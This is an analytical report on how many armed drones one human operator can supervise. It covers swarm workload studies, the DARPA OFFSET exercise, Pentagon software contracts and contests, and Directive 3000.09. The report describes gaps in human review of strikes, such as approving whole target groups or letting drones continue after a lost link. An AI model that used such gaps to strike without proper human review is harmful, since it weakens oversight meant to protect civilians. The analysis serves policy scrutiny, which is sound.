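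Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) varied the number of drones in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They recruited 34 people online for two studies. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones flying across a map. Each drone was one of four colors, and one drone vanished in each clip. Participants named its color and rated their workload from one to seven.

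The researchers were mainly interested in the effects of changing a swarm's size. When it changed by two or four drones, accuracy showed no clear pattern. Compared with a steady swarm of the same size, people tended to report at least as much work after a small decrease and no more work after a small increase. Larger changes affected accuracy instead. When the swarm grew by eight drones from one clip to the next, people did worse than when the previous clip had shown the same number, and when it shrank by eight they did better.

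Commanders expect to lose and replace attritable drones during a mission, so the number each operator supervises can change. An operator who suddenly takes over eight more drones from a colleague may miss things that an operator used to the larger number would catch. A staffing plan that assumes a constant number of drones per operator would not account for this.

The task was very simple, however, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most such monitoring. In practice, an operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with unfamiliar problems, which their participants never had to do. The researchers also argue that it is impractical to define one limit for all cases, because the number of vehicles one person can manage varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behavior.

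### One commander and about 100 robots

The best evidence that one person can supervise a very large number of vehicles comes from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a program of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). At its final field exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a team led by Raytheon BBN sent small wheeled robots and drones through a mock town to gather information, find a valuable target and secure it. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

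The commander wore a virtual reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. The team prepared a plan before each mission, and the commander released it in stages. The commander could also order a task, such as surveying a building, and let the software choose suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles then planned their own routes. In an Oregon State University release, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments. She said one person could not drive that many vehicles individually.

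Adams and colleagues collected data on only two commanders. Both had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. They took turns over 12 recorded shifts. Because of rain, four of the shifts were held in a hotel conference room with simulated vehicles. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds an algorithm turned these readings into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, where 60 or more meant overload.

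Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) reached the overload threshold, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The paper reports 3.2 percent, apparently because it divides the overload estimates by the normal ones instead of by the total. Its abstract describes the commander as crossing the threshold "frequently", which can be true despite the short total time because most of the crossings were brief.

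Some periods were much harder than the average. On 16 November the team wanted to impress visitors, so it tried to keep as many vehicles as possible moving for the first 35 minutes. In that period, 16.2 percent of the estimates reached overload, compared with 4.7 percent for the rest of the shift. The commander was creating new tasks and freeing vehicles that had blocked one another. A later overload lasted more than three and a half minutes while the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries.

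Individual exceptions make group control difficult. One commander told the researchers about feeling "red lined" when the software's choice of vehicles couldn't be trusted and every task needed explicit instructions. On one shift, that commander had to pick simulated drones from a staging area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

The overload rate could be too high or too low. The researchers expected vision to be one of the main demands on the commander, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker. They used a model's typical values for visual workload instead, which could hide moments of visual overload. However, stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, well below the algorithm's average of about 47.

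"About 100" also needs qualifying. On 16 November the team had 91 real vehicles and later added 30 simulated ones, and the commander used 103 different vehicles over the shift. Fewer would have been in action at any one time, because the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and the scenario disabled many vehicles early. The next day the commander had more than 100 vehicles carrying out tasks at once, but they were all simulated and couldn't block one another, which removed a major source of work.

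The commander also had a lot of help. Other people replaced batteries, watched for safety problems and revived disabled drones. A team member chose plans and tasks for the commander to issue, such as surveying a particular building, so the commander didn't make all the decisions alone. For the final shift, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area, the team divided the ground between two commanders.

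Adams and colleagues write that the commanders completed their missions, but they list workload estimates, not a mission success score, as their objective measures. Some shifts went badly. On 17 November, communications failures kept nearly all the real vehicles on the ground for the first hour and a half. During the final shift, a commander ordered five drones to attack a fortified target that required several at once, and only one took off. The claim of success is credible as a general judgment from people who were there, but it doesn't show how performance changed as the swarm grew.

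Two experts showed that one person can direct roughly 100 robots through a search when the software handles the routes and someone has planned most of the mission. This is consistent with a fan-out of ten for vehicles that need individual attention. It is much less certain that an ordinary soldier could do the same after a few weeks of training. Speaking about delivery drones, the civilian equivalent, Adams said the work was not "a final solution that shows everything is OK" but a first step toward getting more data, according to Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*.

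### Finishing a mission and judging a strike

The estimate of N, the number of vehicles one person can supervise, depends on what counts as acceptable performance. For an assault, Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring targets destroyed and losses taken. These measures would show whether the attack worked, but an operator could score well on both and still approve strikes on civilians.

Suppose 100 drones propose 100 targets, five of which are wrong. An operator who approves everything destroys all 95 real targets, works quickly and probably reports a low workload. A more careful operator refuses the five wrong targets but also refuses three real ones by mistake, and probably works harder. The first operator therefore scores better on workload and mission completion, despite having approved the five wrong targets.

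Lethal use requires an operator to identify targets correctly and refuse bad strikes in time. To test this, researchers would have to include some wrong targets, count how many of them the operator approved and how many real targets the operator refused, and time each decision. They would then have to repeat the test with different numbers of vehicles per operator. Neither Cummings and Mitchell nor the later studies did this.

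| Study | People | Vehicles per person | What the researchers measured | Strike decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Mitchell | 12 | 4 simulated drones | Waiting times | People could order or veto strikes; correct refusals not measured |
| Hunt and colleagues | 34 | 4 to 24 simulated drones | Noticing a missing drone; workload | None |
| Adams and colleagues | 2 | About 100 real and simulated vehicles | Workload | Machine-readable tags identified the targets |

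OFFSET deliberately made identification easy. DARPA put up printed tags, similar to QR codes, to represent hostile fighters, non-combatants and explosives. A vehicle's camera read the tag, the software looked up its meaning, and the commander saw the right icon on the model town. This was a sensible way to test coordination with cheap robots, but it removed the hardest part of a real strike decision, which is telling whether an untagged person in a doorway is a fighter or a resident.

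Cummings and Mitchell came closer with the version that fired automatically unless the participant vetoed the shot. This put a human on the loop, responsible for judging whether each shot was appropriate. But only three people used this version, each with four drones, and the results concern delays.

With a human in the loop, a drone that waits for attention strikes late or not at all, but with a human on the loop, who can only veto the strike, it strikes without a proper review. Suppose a careful check takes 20 seconds and the operator has 30 seconds to veto. If ten drones find their targets at the same moment, the operator can finish only one check before all ten fire. The other nine strikes go ahead without a proper check, even if the operator's average workload is low because they are idle for the rest of the hour.

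A low workload can also be a problem. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose track of a situation when bored as well as when overloaded. In OFFSET, workload never fell below the algorithm's threshold for too little work, but the commanders had to keep creating tasks and rescuing stuck vehicles. More reliable software would remove much of that work, and a commander who mostly watches might miss a wrong target.

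None of these studies tested whether a person supervising dozens of vehicles can identify targets correctly or refuse a bad strike in time. Researchers could adapt OFFSET's methods to test this. They could mislabel some of the non-combatants as hostile, give the commander a picture that reveals each mistake, and count how many mistakes the commander catches with 10, 30 and 100 vehicles.

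## Software that puts one operator in charge of many vehicles

The OFFSET commanders managed about 100 robots because software planned the routes and a large team kept the system running. The Pentagon has since tried to buy software that would let ordinary troops do something similar, first through Replicator and then through a contest with up to $100 million in prizes. The software's vendors talk about hundreds or thousands of vehicles. In reported cases where one operator ran an armed group of vehicles in combat or in a test strike, the group mostly had three to five vehicles.

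### Replicator's two software projects

In November 2024 the DIU gave seven companies contracts to build prototype software for Replicator. Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero won contracts for Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT), a project meant to automate the coordination of "hundreds or thousands of uncrewed assets", according to Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024). Viasat, Aalyria, Higher Ground and IoT/AI won contracts for Opportunistic, Resilient & Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology (ORIENT), a project meant to keep the vehicles connected under jamming. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils winners of Replicator software contracts* counts 165 proposals for ACT and 130 for ORIENT. The DIU didn't disclose what the contracts were worth, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU picks 7 companies to support Replicator autonomy, C2 efforts*.

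Suppose a drone spots a landing ship. ACT-type software would work out which boat or munition should go after it, and an ORIENT-type network would carry the message there. The network might use a satellite link, or relay the message through nearby vehicles if that link is down. Defense Daily reported that the DIU wanted operators to be able to "direct and redirect" different types of drone in real time, and preferred networks that vehicles can join or leave automatically. This matters for attritable vehicles because the fleet constantly loses some and adds replacements.

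None of the large numbers attached to these contracts is a number of vehicles per operator (N). L3Harris (2024) described a system that can operate hundreds or even thousands of vehicles at once. Anduril promised to coordinate thousands without reliable communications or satellite navigation, according to ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024). The DIU came closest to specifying N in July 2024, when it requested user interfaces designed to manage hundreds of vehicles, according to the trade-press notice *DIU Solicits Tech Proposals for Autonomous Collaborative Teaming*. But 20 people in a control room could share such an interface.

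The tests Anduril cited for its product, Lattice, were much smaller. Defense One reported that Navy operators in a Pacific Fleet exercise used it to connect more than a dozen uncrewed systems and data feeds. In an Army test called EDGE23, one soldier used it to manage "multiple uncrewed aircraft" that found and destroyed a surface-to-air missile site. Only the Army test bears on N, and "multiple" could mean two.

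The DIU bought the software separately from the vehicles, so someone still had to make the two work together. Kumar said that month that the vehicles might need hardware fixes before they could run the software, and that the DIU would test the combination as the software matured. The deadline for fielding thousands of vehicles was then nine months away. Doug Beck, the DIU's director, said the program was also working on doctrine, training and personnel, which suggests he didn't expect software alone to solve staffing.

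### Failures in exercises

Ten months after the awards, the Wall Street Journal reported that the software frequently failed to identify targets or coordinate fleets of vehicles in field exercises, according to Newsmax's summary of the investigation. The program struggled in particular to get drones from several companies to carry out a mission together, which was the purpose of ACT. The summary doesn't give a failure rate or link the failures to any of the three ACT vendors.

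After each such failure, a person has to take over and study the video or direct the vehicles one by one. An operator with 50 drones could cope if a tenth of them needed individual handling, since five is within the limit of about six from the earlier queueing example. If a third needed it, the operator would have about 17 to handle and couldn't keep up.

A Pentagon analysis described by the Journal also found that many of the systems would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed GPS and communications. Jamming is more disruptive when one operator controls many vehicles, because losing contact with a swarm of 50 leaves all 50 continuing on their last instructions.

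### The Orchestrator contest

On 13 January 2026 the DIU, DAWG and the Navy opened a contest for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns one person's instruction into tasks for many vehicles of different makes. Companies could win up to $100 million in total, and the government expected to make several awards, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Operators would give instructions by voice, text or touch. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then DAWG's director, wanted them to describe the desired effects in plain language instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

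At the time, troops mostly controlled their drones individually. The Army's uncrewed formations had used one operator per vehicle, without a shared network or common control, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*. The underlying problem was labor, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, because commanders "can't spare troops to operate one drone at a time, as Ukrainian units do".

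According to UAS Vision's *Defense Innovation Unit Wants Containerised Autonomous Drone Delivery Systems*, the DIU made a similar complaint in a separate project for launching drones from containers: current drones often need one person per platform, which "does not scale". But it was referring to soldiers who launch, recover and refit each drone by hand, which is mostly the work of a launch crew. A container that did this work automatically would greatly reduce the number of people needed without changing N.

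### How one order becomes many tasks

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes sample orders from the DIU's guidance to companies. One is for five craft to take up a diagonal formation. Another is for vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo".

The second order is harder than it looks because "hold position" means something different for each type of vehicle. A boat can idle, while a small helicopter drone uses up its battery by hovering and might have to land. A fixed-wing drone can't stop, so it has to circle. The software needs this information for every model in the fleet and must write a separate task for each. It also has to turn Line Bravo into coordinates and select which vehicle's sensors will monitor it.

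The software then has to classify what counts as a threat. If a fishing boat crosses the line, the software must either recognize it as harmless or leave the decision to the operator, which takes up the attention the software was supposed to save. The order also doesn't specify what the vehicles should do once a threat has crossed. A human subordinate would probably know this from the briefing, but someone has to give the software that rule beforehand, especially if the vehicles are armed.

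Fury, a Scout AI product, gives an idea of the later steps. The word "Orchestrator" in its name doesn't make it an entry in the Pentagon's contest. According to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, Fury gives each vehicle its task in ordinary language, follows its progress and changes the plan as the situation changes. When one drone finds the target, Fury redirects the others to support it. It also enforces limits on timing and on what each vehicle is authorized to do. The DIU's contest also requires vehicles to stay within constraints that the operator has set, according to NextGen Defense.

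### Whether plain language raises N

Speaking is quicker than clicking through menus, but voice control probably helps less than it seems to. The drone in the fan-out example flies alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, so one person can handle ten. Suppose the operator spends 15 seconds of that minute entering the order and the other 45 working out what is happening and what to do. Even if voice control cut the 15 seconds to nothing, one person could handle only 9 ÷ 0.75 + 1 = 13 drones.

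Software that plans for a group and adapts without an operator's help could raise N much further, because each vehicle would need attention for less time and could go longer without it. Breaking Defense considers developing such software one of the contest's two hard technical problems. The other is getting voice control to work in the noise of battle.

Plain-language commands might also make a higher N less necessary. Breaking Defense reports that the aim is for ordinary service members to be able to command a group of vehicles without special training. If that worked, the pool of operators would grow from a few thousand specialists to nearly everyone in uniform, and a military could use many more vehicles at an N of two or three. The contest therefore supports both raising N and adding operators, and a successful entry wouldn't show which of these the Pentagon intends to rely on.

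A mistake in an order to a group also affects every drone in it. A pilot who mishears "north" as "south" sends one drone the wrong way, but software that makes the same mistake sends the whole group the wrong way. Some defense officials are worried about this kind of error. Manson's February 2026 Bloomberg report, *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, cites several people who thought it important to limit generative AI (the technology behind chatbots) to translating orders and not let it control how the drones behave. OpenAI accepted a similar restriction in a bid led by Applied Intuition, under which its technology would convert commanders' instructions but have no role in operating the swarm or in targeting.

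That restriction is sensible but hard to apply to an order like the one about Line Bravo. Someone or something has to define "threat" before the vehicles can act on the order. If the language model's translation supplies the definition, the model has influenced the targeting without steering a drone. Reading the order back to the operator in precise terms would catch some errors, but each check takes a few seconds of the operator's time.

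### What happens when the link fails

The DIU told companies that the Orchestrator must work with intermittent links and may eventually have to run without access to the cloud. Its display must also give operators a realistic picture of which vehicles they can reach, "preventing false assumptions of control".

This requirement directly affects N. Suppose a display shows 40 vehicles, but 30 are out of contact and won't be reachable again before they finish their mission. The operator is supervising only ten, so the display exaggerates both the ratio and the amount of human control. If the 30 were due to reconnect in an hour, they would still count, as an underwater vehicle does between contacts.

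Even with an accurate display, the 30 vehicles need a rule for what to do while they are out of contact. They could turn back, stay where they are or carry on. Turning back is the cautious choice for an armed vehicle, but then an enemy could defeat the whole swarm just by jamming it. If the vehicles carry on, a conditional order such as "wait unless a threat crosses the line" stays in force after the person who gave it can no longer withdraw it. The commander would have to choose between these risks before the mission, possibly differently for each type of vehicle.

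### How the Pentagon tests the entries

Companies had until 25 January 2026 to apply, and those selected had to be ready for testing within ten days. The contest runs in rounds called sprints, each harder than the last, and a company that fails one is eliminated. According to Manson, the DIU selected only a handful of entrants, including SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, and planned five phases. The first involves only software, and live vehicles come later. Subsequent phases add "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", which presumably covers everything from takeoff to the end of the mission, whether or not it ends in a strike.

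The Pentagon said on 19 November 2026 that evaluators were testing the entries live and judging whether they reduced the operator's workload and could work with a variety of vehicles, according to ExecutiveGov. The Pentagon said it would publish the results when the contest ended. Breaking Defense had reported in January that the stages would run consecutively over six months, so on that schedule the contest should have finished around August.

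ExecutiveGov says the software is intended to put one operator in charge of many different vehicles, and Sada El-Balad, an Egyptian news site, gives the same account of the November statement. This is close to a declared intention to raise N, but it includes no number. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a minimum N for entries or a maximum workload for operators.

Without either figure, it is unclear what passing means. An entry could reduce workload by making it easier to run three drones, and still be useless for 30. Or it could let someone issue orders to 30 vehicles but leave that person too busy to notice when one went wrong. A more informative test would set a workload limit and measure how many vehicles an operator could handle within it. For example, it could require operators to be busy less than 70 percent of the time, since Cummings and Mitchell reported worse performance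 above that level. The test would also have to include wrong targets, because an operator's workload could be low simply from approving everything.

### NODA AI's contract

On 17 August 2026 NODA AI (2026), a company in Austin, Texas, announced that the Pentagon had awarded it a $100 million contract for software of this kind. The company says its product, which it calls an orchestrator, interprets a commander's intent, works out what the available vehicles can do and keeps a mission going when communications fail. NODA AI lists LUCAS, the low-cost attack drone, among the systems it works with, and says that makers don't have to modify their vehicles.

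All of this is the company's own account, which doesn't name the office that awarded the contract, mention the DIU's contest or give a number of vehicles per operator. It is doubtful that NODA AI won the contest, despite the matching figure of $100 million. In the contest, that was the most that all the winners together could receive, and in November the Pentagon still described the end of the contest as in the future.

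The award could still have a looser connection to the contest. The DIU had promised that companies which performed well would move immediately to follow-on contracts, and a six-month contest should have produced some around August. But several parts of the Pentagon were buying drone software in 2026, and any of them could have signed this contract. Until the Pentagon names the office that did, it is safest to count the NODA AI award as a separate purchase. The award is evidence that the Pentagon will pay for orchestration software, but not that the software lets one person supervise a large fleet.

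### Demonstrations with one operator

The clearest American demonstration with a published number of vehicles per operator is Swarm Forge, an experiment the Pentagon's research and engineering office held on 8 January 2026, five days before the contest opened. One lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. N was therefore four, or three counting only the attack drones. Breaking Defense doesn't mention live warheads.

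The narrator of the Pentagon's video gives a different impression of who chose the targets, saying that "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit". Both descriptions could be accurate if the operator marked the tanks and the lead drone then located them for the others, in which case a person approved each target moments before the strike. But if the operator only told the drones to look for tanks, the person approved a category and the lead drone chose the individual targets. The difference hardly matters with three tanks on a test range, but it would matter on a road where the lead drone could mistake a tractor or an ambulance for a tank.

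Breaking Defense's account of the experiment doesn't cover what happens when a link is lost. A formation with a leader has at least two links that can fail. If the operator lost contact after designating the targets, the drones could presumably finish the attack, but nobody could call it off. If an enemy shot down the leader, the other three would need a new leader or their own way to find the tanks.

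In Ukrainian forces, one operator has reportedly controlled three vehicles with Swarmer's software and five in Lasar's Group. These figures deserve more weight than those from a staged test because they were reached against an enemy who jams and shoots back. They don't show who approved each drop, but one person has plenty of time to approve drops from Swarmer's two bombers individually. Swarmer's tests with up to 25 drones deserve less weight because a company can rerun a test that goes badly.

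NextGen Defense describes footage from Scout AI in which the company's Fury software carries out an attack from start to finish. After confirming a person's orders, Fury moved several ground vehicles into hidden positions. The vehicles launched drones to search for the target, and when the drones found it, one attacked. Uncrewed Systems says that Fury keeps a human operator "in the loop for supervision", which could mean that the drone needed the operator's approval to attack, or only that the operator could have stopped it.

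The software had less to do in earlier American experiments with larger groups. The Navy's SWARM event used about a dozen boats in very simple maneuvers, and the Navy's LOCUST drones flew choreographed ones, according to Defense One. OFFSET involved far more vehicles and more realistic tasks, but it used no weapons, and printed tags identified the targets.

### From four drones to thousands

An N of three to five seems tiny compared with the thousands of vehicles that contracts aim to coordinate. The table shows how much N matters by giving the total number of operators for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, about Replicator's scale, and for one of 300,000. As in the earlier example, it assumes that a third of the vehicles are in use at a time and that operators work in three shifts.

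| Vehicles per operator (N) | Basis for the figure | Operators for 3,000 vehicles | Operators for 300,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Swarmer in combat | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | Swarm Forge test | 750 | 75,000 |
| 5 | Lasar's Group | 600 | 60,000 |
| 25 | Swarmer's largest tests, if one person supervised | 120 | 12,000 |
| 100 | OFFSET, roughly, without weapons | 30 | 3,000 |

At Replicator's scale, an N of five would be enough, because the Pentagon would need only 600 operators. It could have used thousands of vehicles without anyone supervising a hundred of them, if what Ukrainian pilots do with bombers also works for a mix of boats, aircraft and underwater vehicles. That is far from certain, given how badly the mixed fleets in the Journal's account performed.

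Such a force would still need software that coordinates hundreds or thousands of vehicles. With 1,000 vehicles in use and five per operator, 200 groups would operate in the same stretch of sea, and without coordination many might attack the same ship. The large numbers in the ACT contracts make sense for this purpose. One system could divide the targets among all 200 groups while each operator supervised only five vehicles.

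At five vehicles per operator, a fleet of 300,000 would require 60,000 operators, nearly 5 percent of everyone on active duty, so the Pentagon would have a strong incentive to aim for 25 or 100 vehicles per operator. No public demonstration with live weapons has come close to those ratios.

Raising N that far would also change how targets get approved. In Swarm Forge, the operator had three attack drones. At one minute per target, approving their targets takes three minutes, which is manageable in most battles. An operator with 100 drones in the same proportions would have 75 attack drones, and approving their targets would take 75 minutes. If the 75 were Switchblades launched together, they would run out of power after about 40 minutes, with roughly 35 targets still waiting for approval.

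## What officials have said about human supervision at this scale

Officials often promise human control, which can mean that a person is responsible for a strike, can stop it, or approves it beforehand. An operator with 75 attack drones needs 75 minutes for approvals only if a person must approve each target. Officials could also promise a maximum number of vehicles per operator (N).

American officials have mostly promised that a human will be responsible for what the drones do. This limits N, the number of vehicles per operator, less than a promise that somebody can stop or must approve each strike. One commander can be responsible for 1,000 drones, just as a ship's captain is responsible for everything the crew does. If somebody must be able to stop each strike, N can't exceed the number of vehicles that person can watch closely enough to notice a mistake. If somebody must approve each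 strike, N also depends on how long each decision takes and how many are needed at once.

### Hicks's remarks in 2023

In her speech launching Replicator, Hicks said the Pentagon would develop and field the systems "in line with our responsible and ethical approach" to AI and autonomy, as The War Zone (2023) reported. The magazine reasonably took this as a sign that Replicator might keep humans in the loop, especially for decisions to use lethal force, but Hicks didn't promise that in the remarks it quoted. In January 2023 she had committed the Pentagon to developing and using all its weapons "in a responsible and lawful manner", according to the U.S. Department of Defense, a standard an operator could meet with one drone or with 100.

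Some of Hicks's other remarks bear on N indirectly. She said that attritable systems "put fewer people in the line of fire", which doesn't necessarily mean fewer operators, because an operator 40 kilometers behind the front is out of the line of fire even with a single drone. She also wanted the systems to "empower the lowest possible echelons", meaning the smallest units. If anything, this fits a low N, because it spreads the vehicles among many soldiers rather than a few.

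Hicks also wanted Replicator's systems to keep working when communications were "limited, intermittent, degraded, or denied". Nobody can call off a strike while an enemy is blocking all communications, so a promise that a person could always intervene would have conflicted with that goal. Hicks doesn't appear to have made such a promise.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Hicks approved the 2023 version seven months before she announced Replicator. The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

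Before a battle, the services must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. They must also certify that its operators have had the training to use judgment. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs, which the weapon performs, and how to switch functions on and off. During an attack, the weapon must stay within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator.

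The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so reviewers could reasonably decide that a missile defense system needs less human judgment during an attack than a drone hunting for vehicles in a town.

The directive requires less than a human in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and sets out how the services can get permission to develop and field one. They wouldn't need that procedure if a person had to approve every strike. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

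A service generally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Lawmakers have drafted a notification requirement for these waivers, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Neither the principles nor the rest of the directive specifies how many systems one person should be able to deactivate at once, or how quickly.

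### How the directive applies to one operator with many drones

The directive's main legal distinction depends on who selects the target, regardless of the number of vehicles per operator. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. A particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

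The two accounts of who chose the targets in Swarm Forge, the Pentagon's January 2026 test, lead to different classifications under this rule. If the operator marked three particular tanks and the drones then attacked them, the drones were semi-autonomous. If the operator only told them to look for tanks, they were acting as autonomous weapons. The test didn't need approval for fielding, because the directive doesn't count experiments as fielding. But a service would need senior approval to issue the drones to troops only if they were to act as autonomous weapons.

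The rule about groups also makes a high N much easier. If an operator sees ten landing ships sailing together, selects them as a group and sends 100 drones, the software can decide which drone attacks which ship and when. The weapons remain semi-autonomous as long as they attack only that flotilla, so an N of 100 needs one selection by the operator and no senior review. If the operator had to approve each drone's target separately, at one minute each, the same attack would take 100 minutes to approve.

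Selecting ten ships as a group is defensible if all ten are warships. If one is a civilian ferry sailing nearby, the operator needs enough time to notice it before selecting the group. The directive still requires operators to take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war when they select several targets at once. But it doesn't set a minimum time for checking the targets, so the amount of checking depends on the operator and the unit's procedures.

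Many vehicles in the Pentagon's mass programs fall outside the directive. It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, which would exclude the Ghost-X, the C-100 and a GARC boat used only for reconnaissance. It also doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand. The directive's examples are laser-guided and wire-guided weapons, but this exception might well cover an FPV drone that a soldier steers into a target. A LUCAS flying a preset route to a runway probably counts as semi-autonomous because somebody chose the runway before launch, so it could avoid the senior review even if nobody could influence it for six hours after launch.

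An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Increasing the number of vehicles per operator doesn't by itself require one. Going from five drones per operator to 50 would probably require new algorithms, so a review might happen anyway. But if the software could already handle 50 and the unit had been using fewer out of caution, a commander could apparently make the change without a review.

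The directive could still limit N indirectly. It has a separate category for operator-supervised weapons, which must let operators stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In the earlier example of ten drones that find targets at the same moment, the operator can check only one before all ten fire. A weapon could therefore meet this definition when each operator has one drone but fail it when each has ten. Reviewers who applied the definition strictly would have to test the weapon with as many drones per operator as its users intended.

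The directive doesn't forbid such a test, and the requirement for realistic testing arguably implies it. But the reviewers' checklist, which covers the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training, doesn't mention staffing. Unless someone asked about the number of drones per operator, a service could submit results from a test with three and then use 30.

### The "single operator" statement

The most direct statement that Replicator would raise the number of vehicles per operator is poorly sourced. Osborn's *Replicator will field thousands of new low-cost, attributable drones within two-years* quotes "Pentagon statements" about the program: "Autonomy allows a single operator to control multiple vehicles and operate at scale." Osborn doesn't name the document or the speaker, or give a date.

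The statement must date from after Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023, and probably from before the August 2025 deadline, because the article treats the two-year goal as still ahead. "Pentagon statements" could mean anything from a speech by Hicks to a feature on a military website. Osborn once worked for the Army's acquisition office and attributes his quotations from Hicks to a Pentagon transcript, so there is no particular reason to think he made the line up. But he repeatedly writes "attributable" where the Pentagon's word is "attritable", so relying on his exact wording is risky.

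According to Osborn, the same statements describe the objective as the ability of US and allied forces "to control mass numbers of systems simultaneously". If the quotation is accurate, it is the clearest sign that the Pentagon openly declared its hope that each operator would control more than one vehicle.

Even so, the statement commits the Pentagon to very little. "Multiple" could mean two. "Allows" describes what autonomy makes possible, so the Pentagon could have bought the software and still given most operators a single drone. The phrase about mass numbers refers to American and allied forces as a whole, not to one person. The statement expresses an intent similar to that in the November 2026 description of the Orchestrator contest, which also put one operator in charge of many vehicles without giving a number. The later description is dated and tied to a known program, so it is safer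 to cite.

Osborn also quotes what he calls a Pentagon essay, again without a title or date. According to the essay, Replicator's systems could survive heavy jamming and continue "without the need for a control link from operators". The article's two quotations describe different ways to use many vehicles with few people, though a reader could easily take them for one idea. If drones never regain a link after launch, the number of vehicles per operator doesn't apply to them, and nobody can recall them.

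### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what the US military attacks, but did not announce the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and reported on it that June in an article carried by NDTV.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions. It describes a future move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

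The published quotations don't make clear whether human monitoring in the doctrine means a human on the loop, as the phrase suggests, or something less. A person who only monitors might watch a strike on a screen with no way to stop it, or no time to.

The doctrine's description of current practice is also broad. A person who launches 50 drones on preset routes initiates an action, and so does a commander who orders a swarm to search a valley and attack any launchers it finds. If initiating an action counts as being in the loop, one person could be in the loop for hundreds of strikes after giving a single order.

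The chapter supports autonomy but warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, although NDTV reports that the doctrine doesn't provide them. The chapter also tells the military to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

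That last provision is a promise of responsibility, which can be kept at any N. A commander can be responsible for the timing of 1,000 strikes without having reviewed any of them. That responsibility gives the commander a strong reason to choose the tools carefully, but it doesn't give anyone more time to look at each target.

When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the Pentagon's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. On the day of Bloomberg's report, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, introduced a network of AI agents and promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

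### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI for national security. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

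The deadline was 3 September, but searches of news coverage up to 2 December 2026 found no updated text of the 2023 directive. The Pentagon may have issued one without telling the public, as it did when it revised the targeting doctrine. Until one turns up, the 2023 directive is the best available guide to the rules.

The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. It says AI systems must be controllable, meaning that somebody can watch how a system works and what results it produces, and can "take corrective action as needed". The ability to correct a system goes further than human monitoring, but the definition doesn't require that ability to rest with one operator, or with anyone watching in real time. A team that reviewed an attack afterwards and changed the software before the next one would arguably have monitored the outcome and corrected the system.

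The memorandum also makes commanders "responsible and accountable", but the obligations concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the privacy of American citizens, not decisions about targets.

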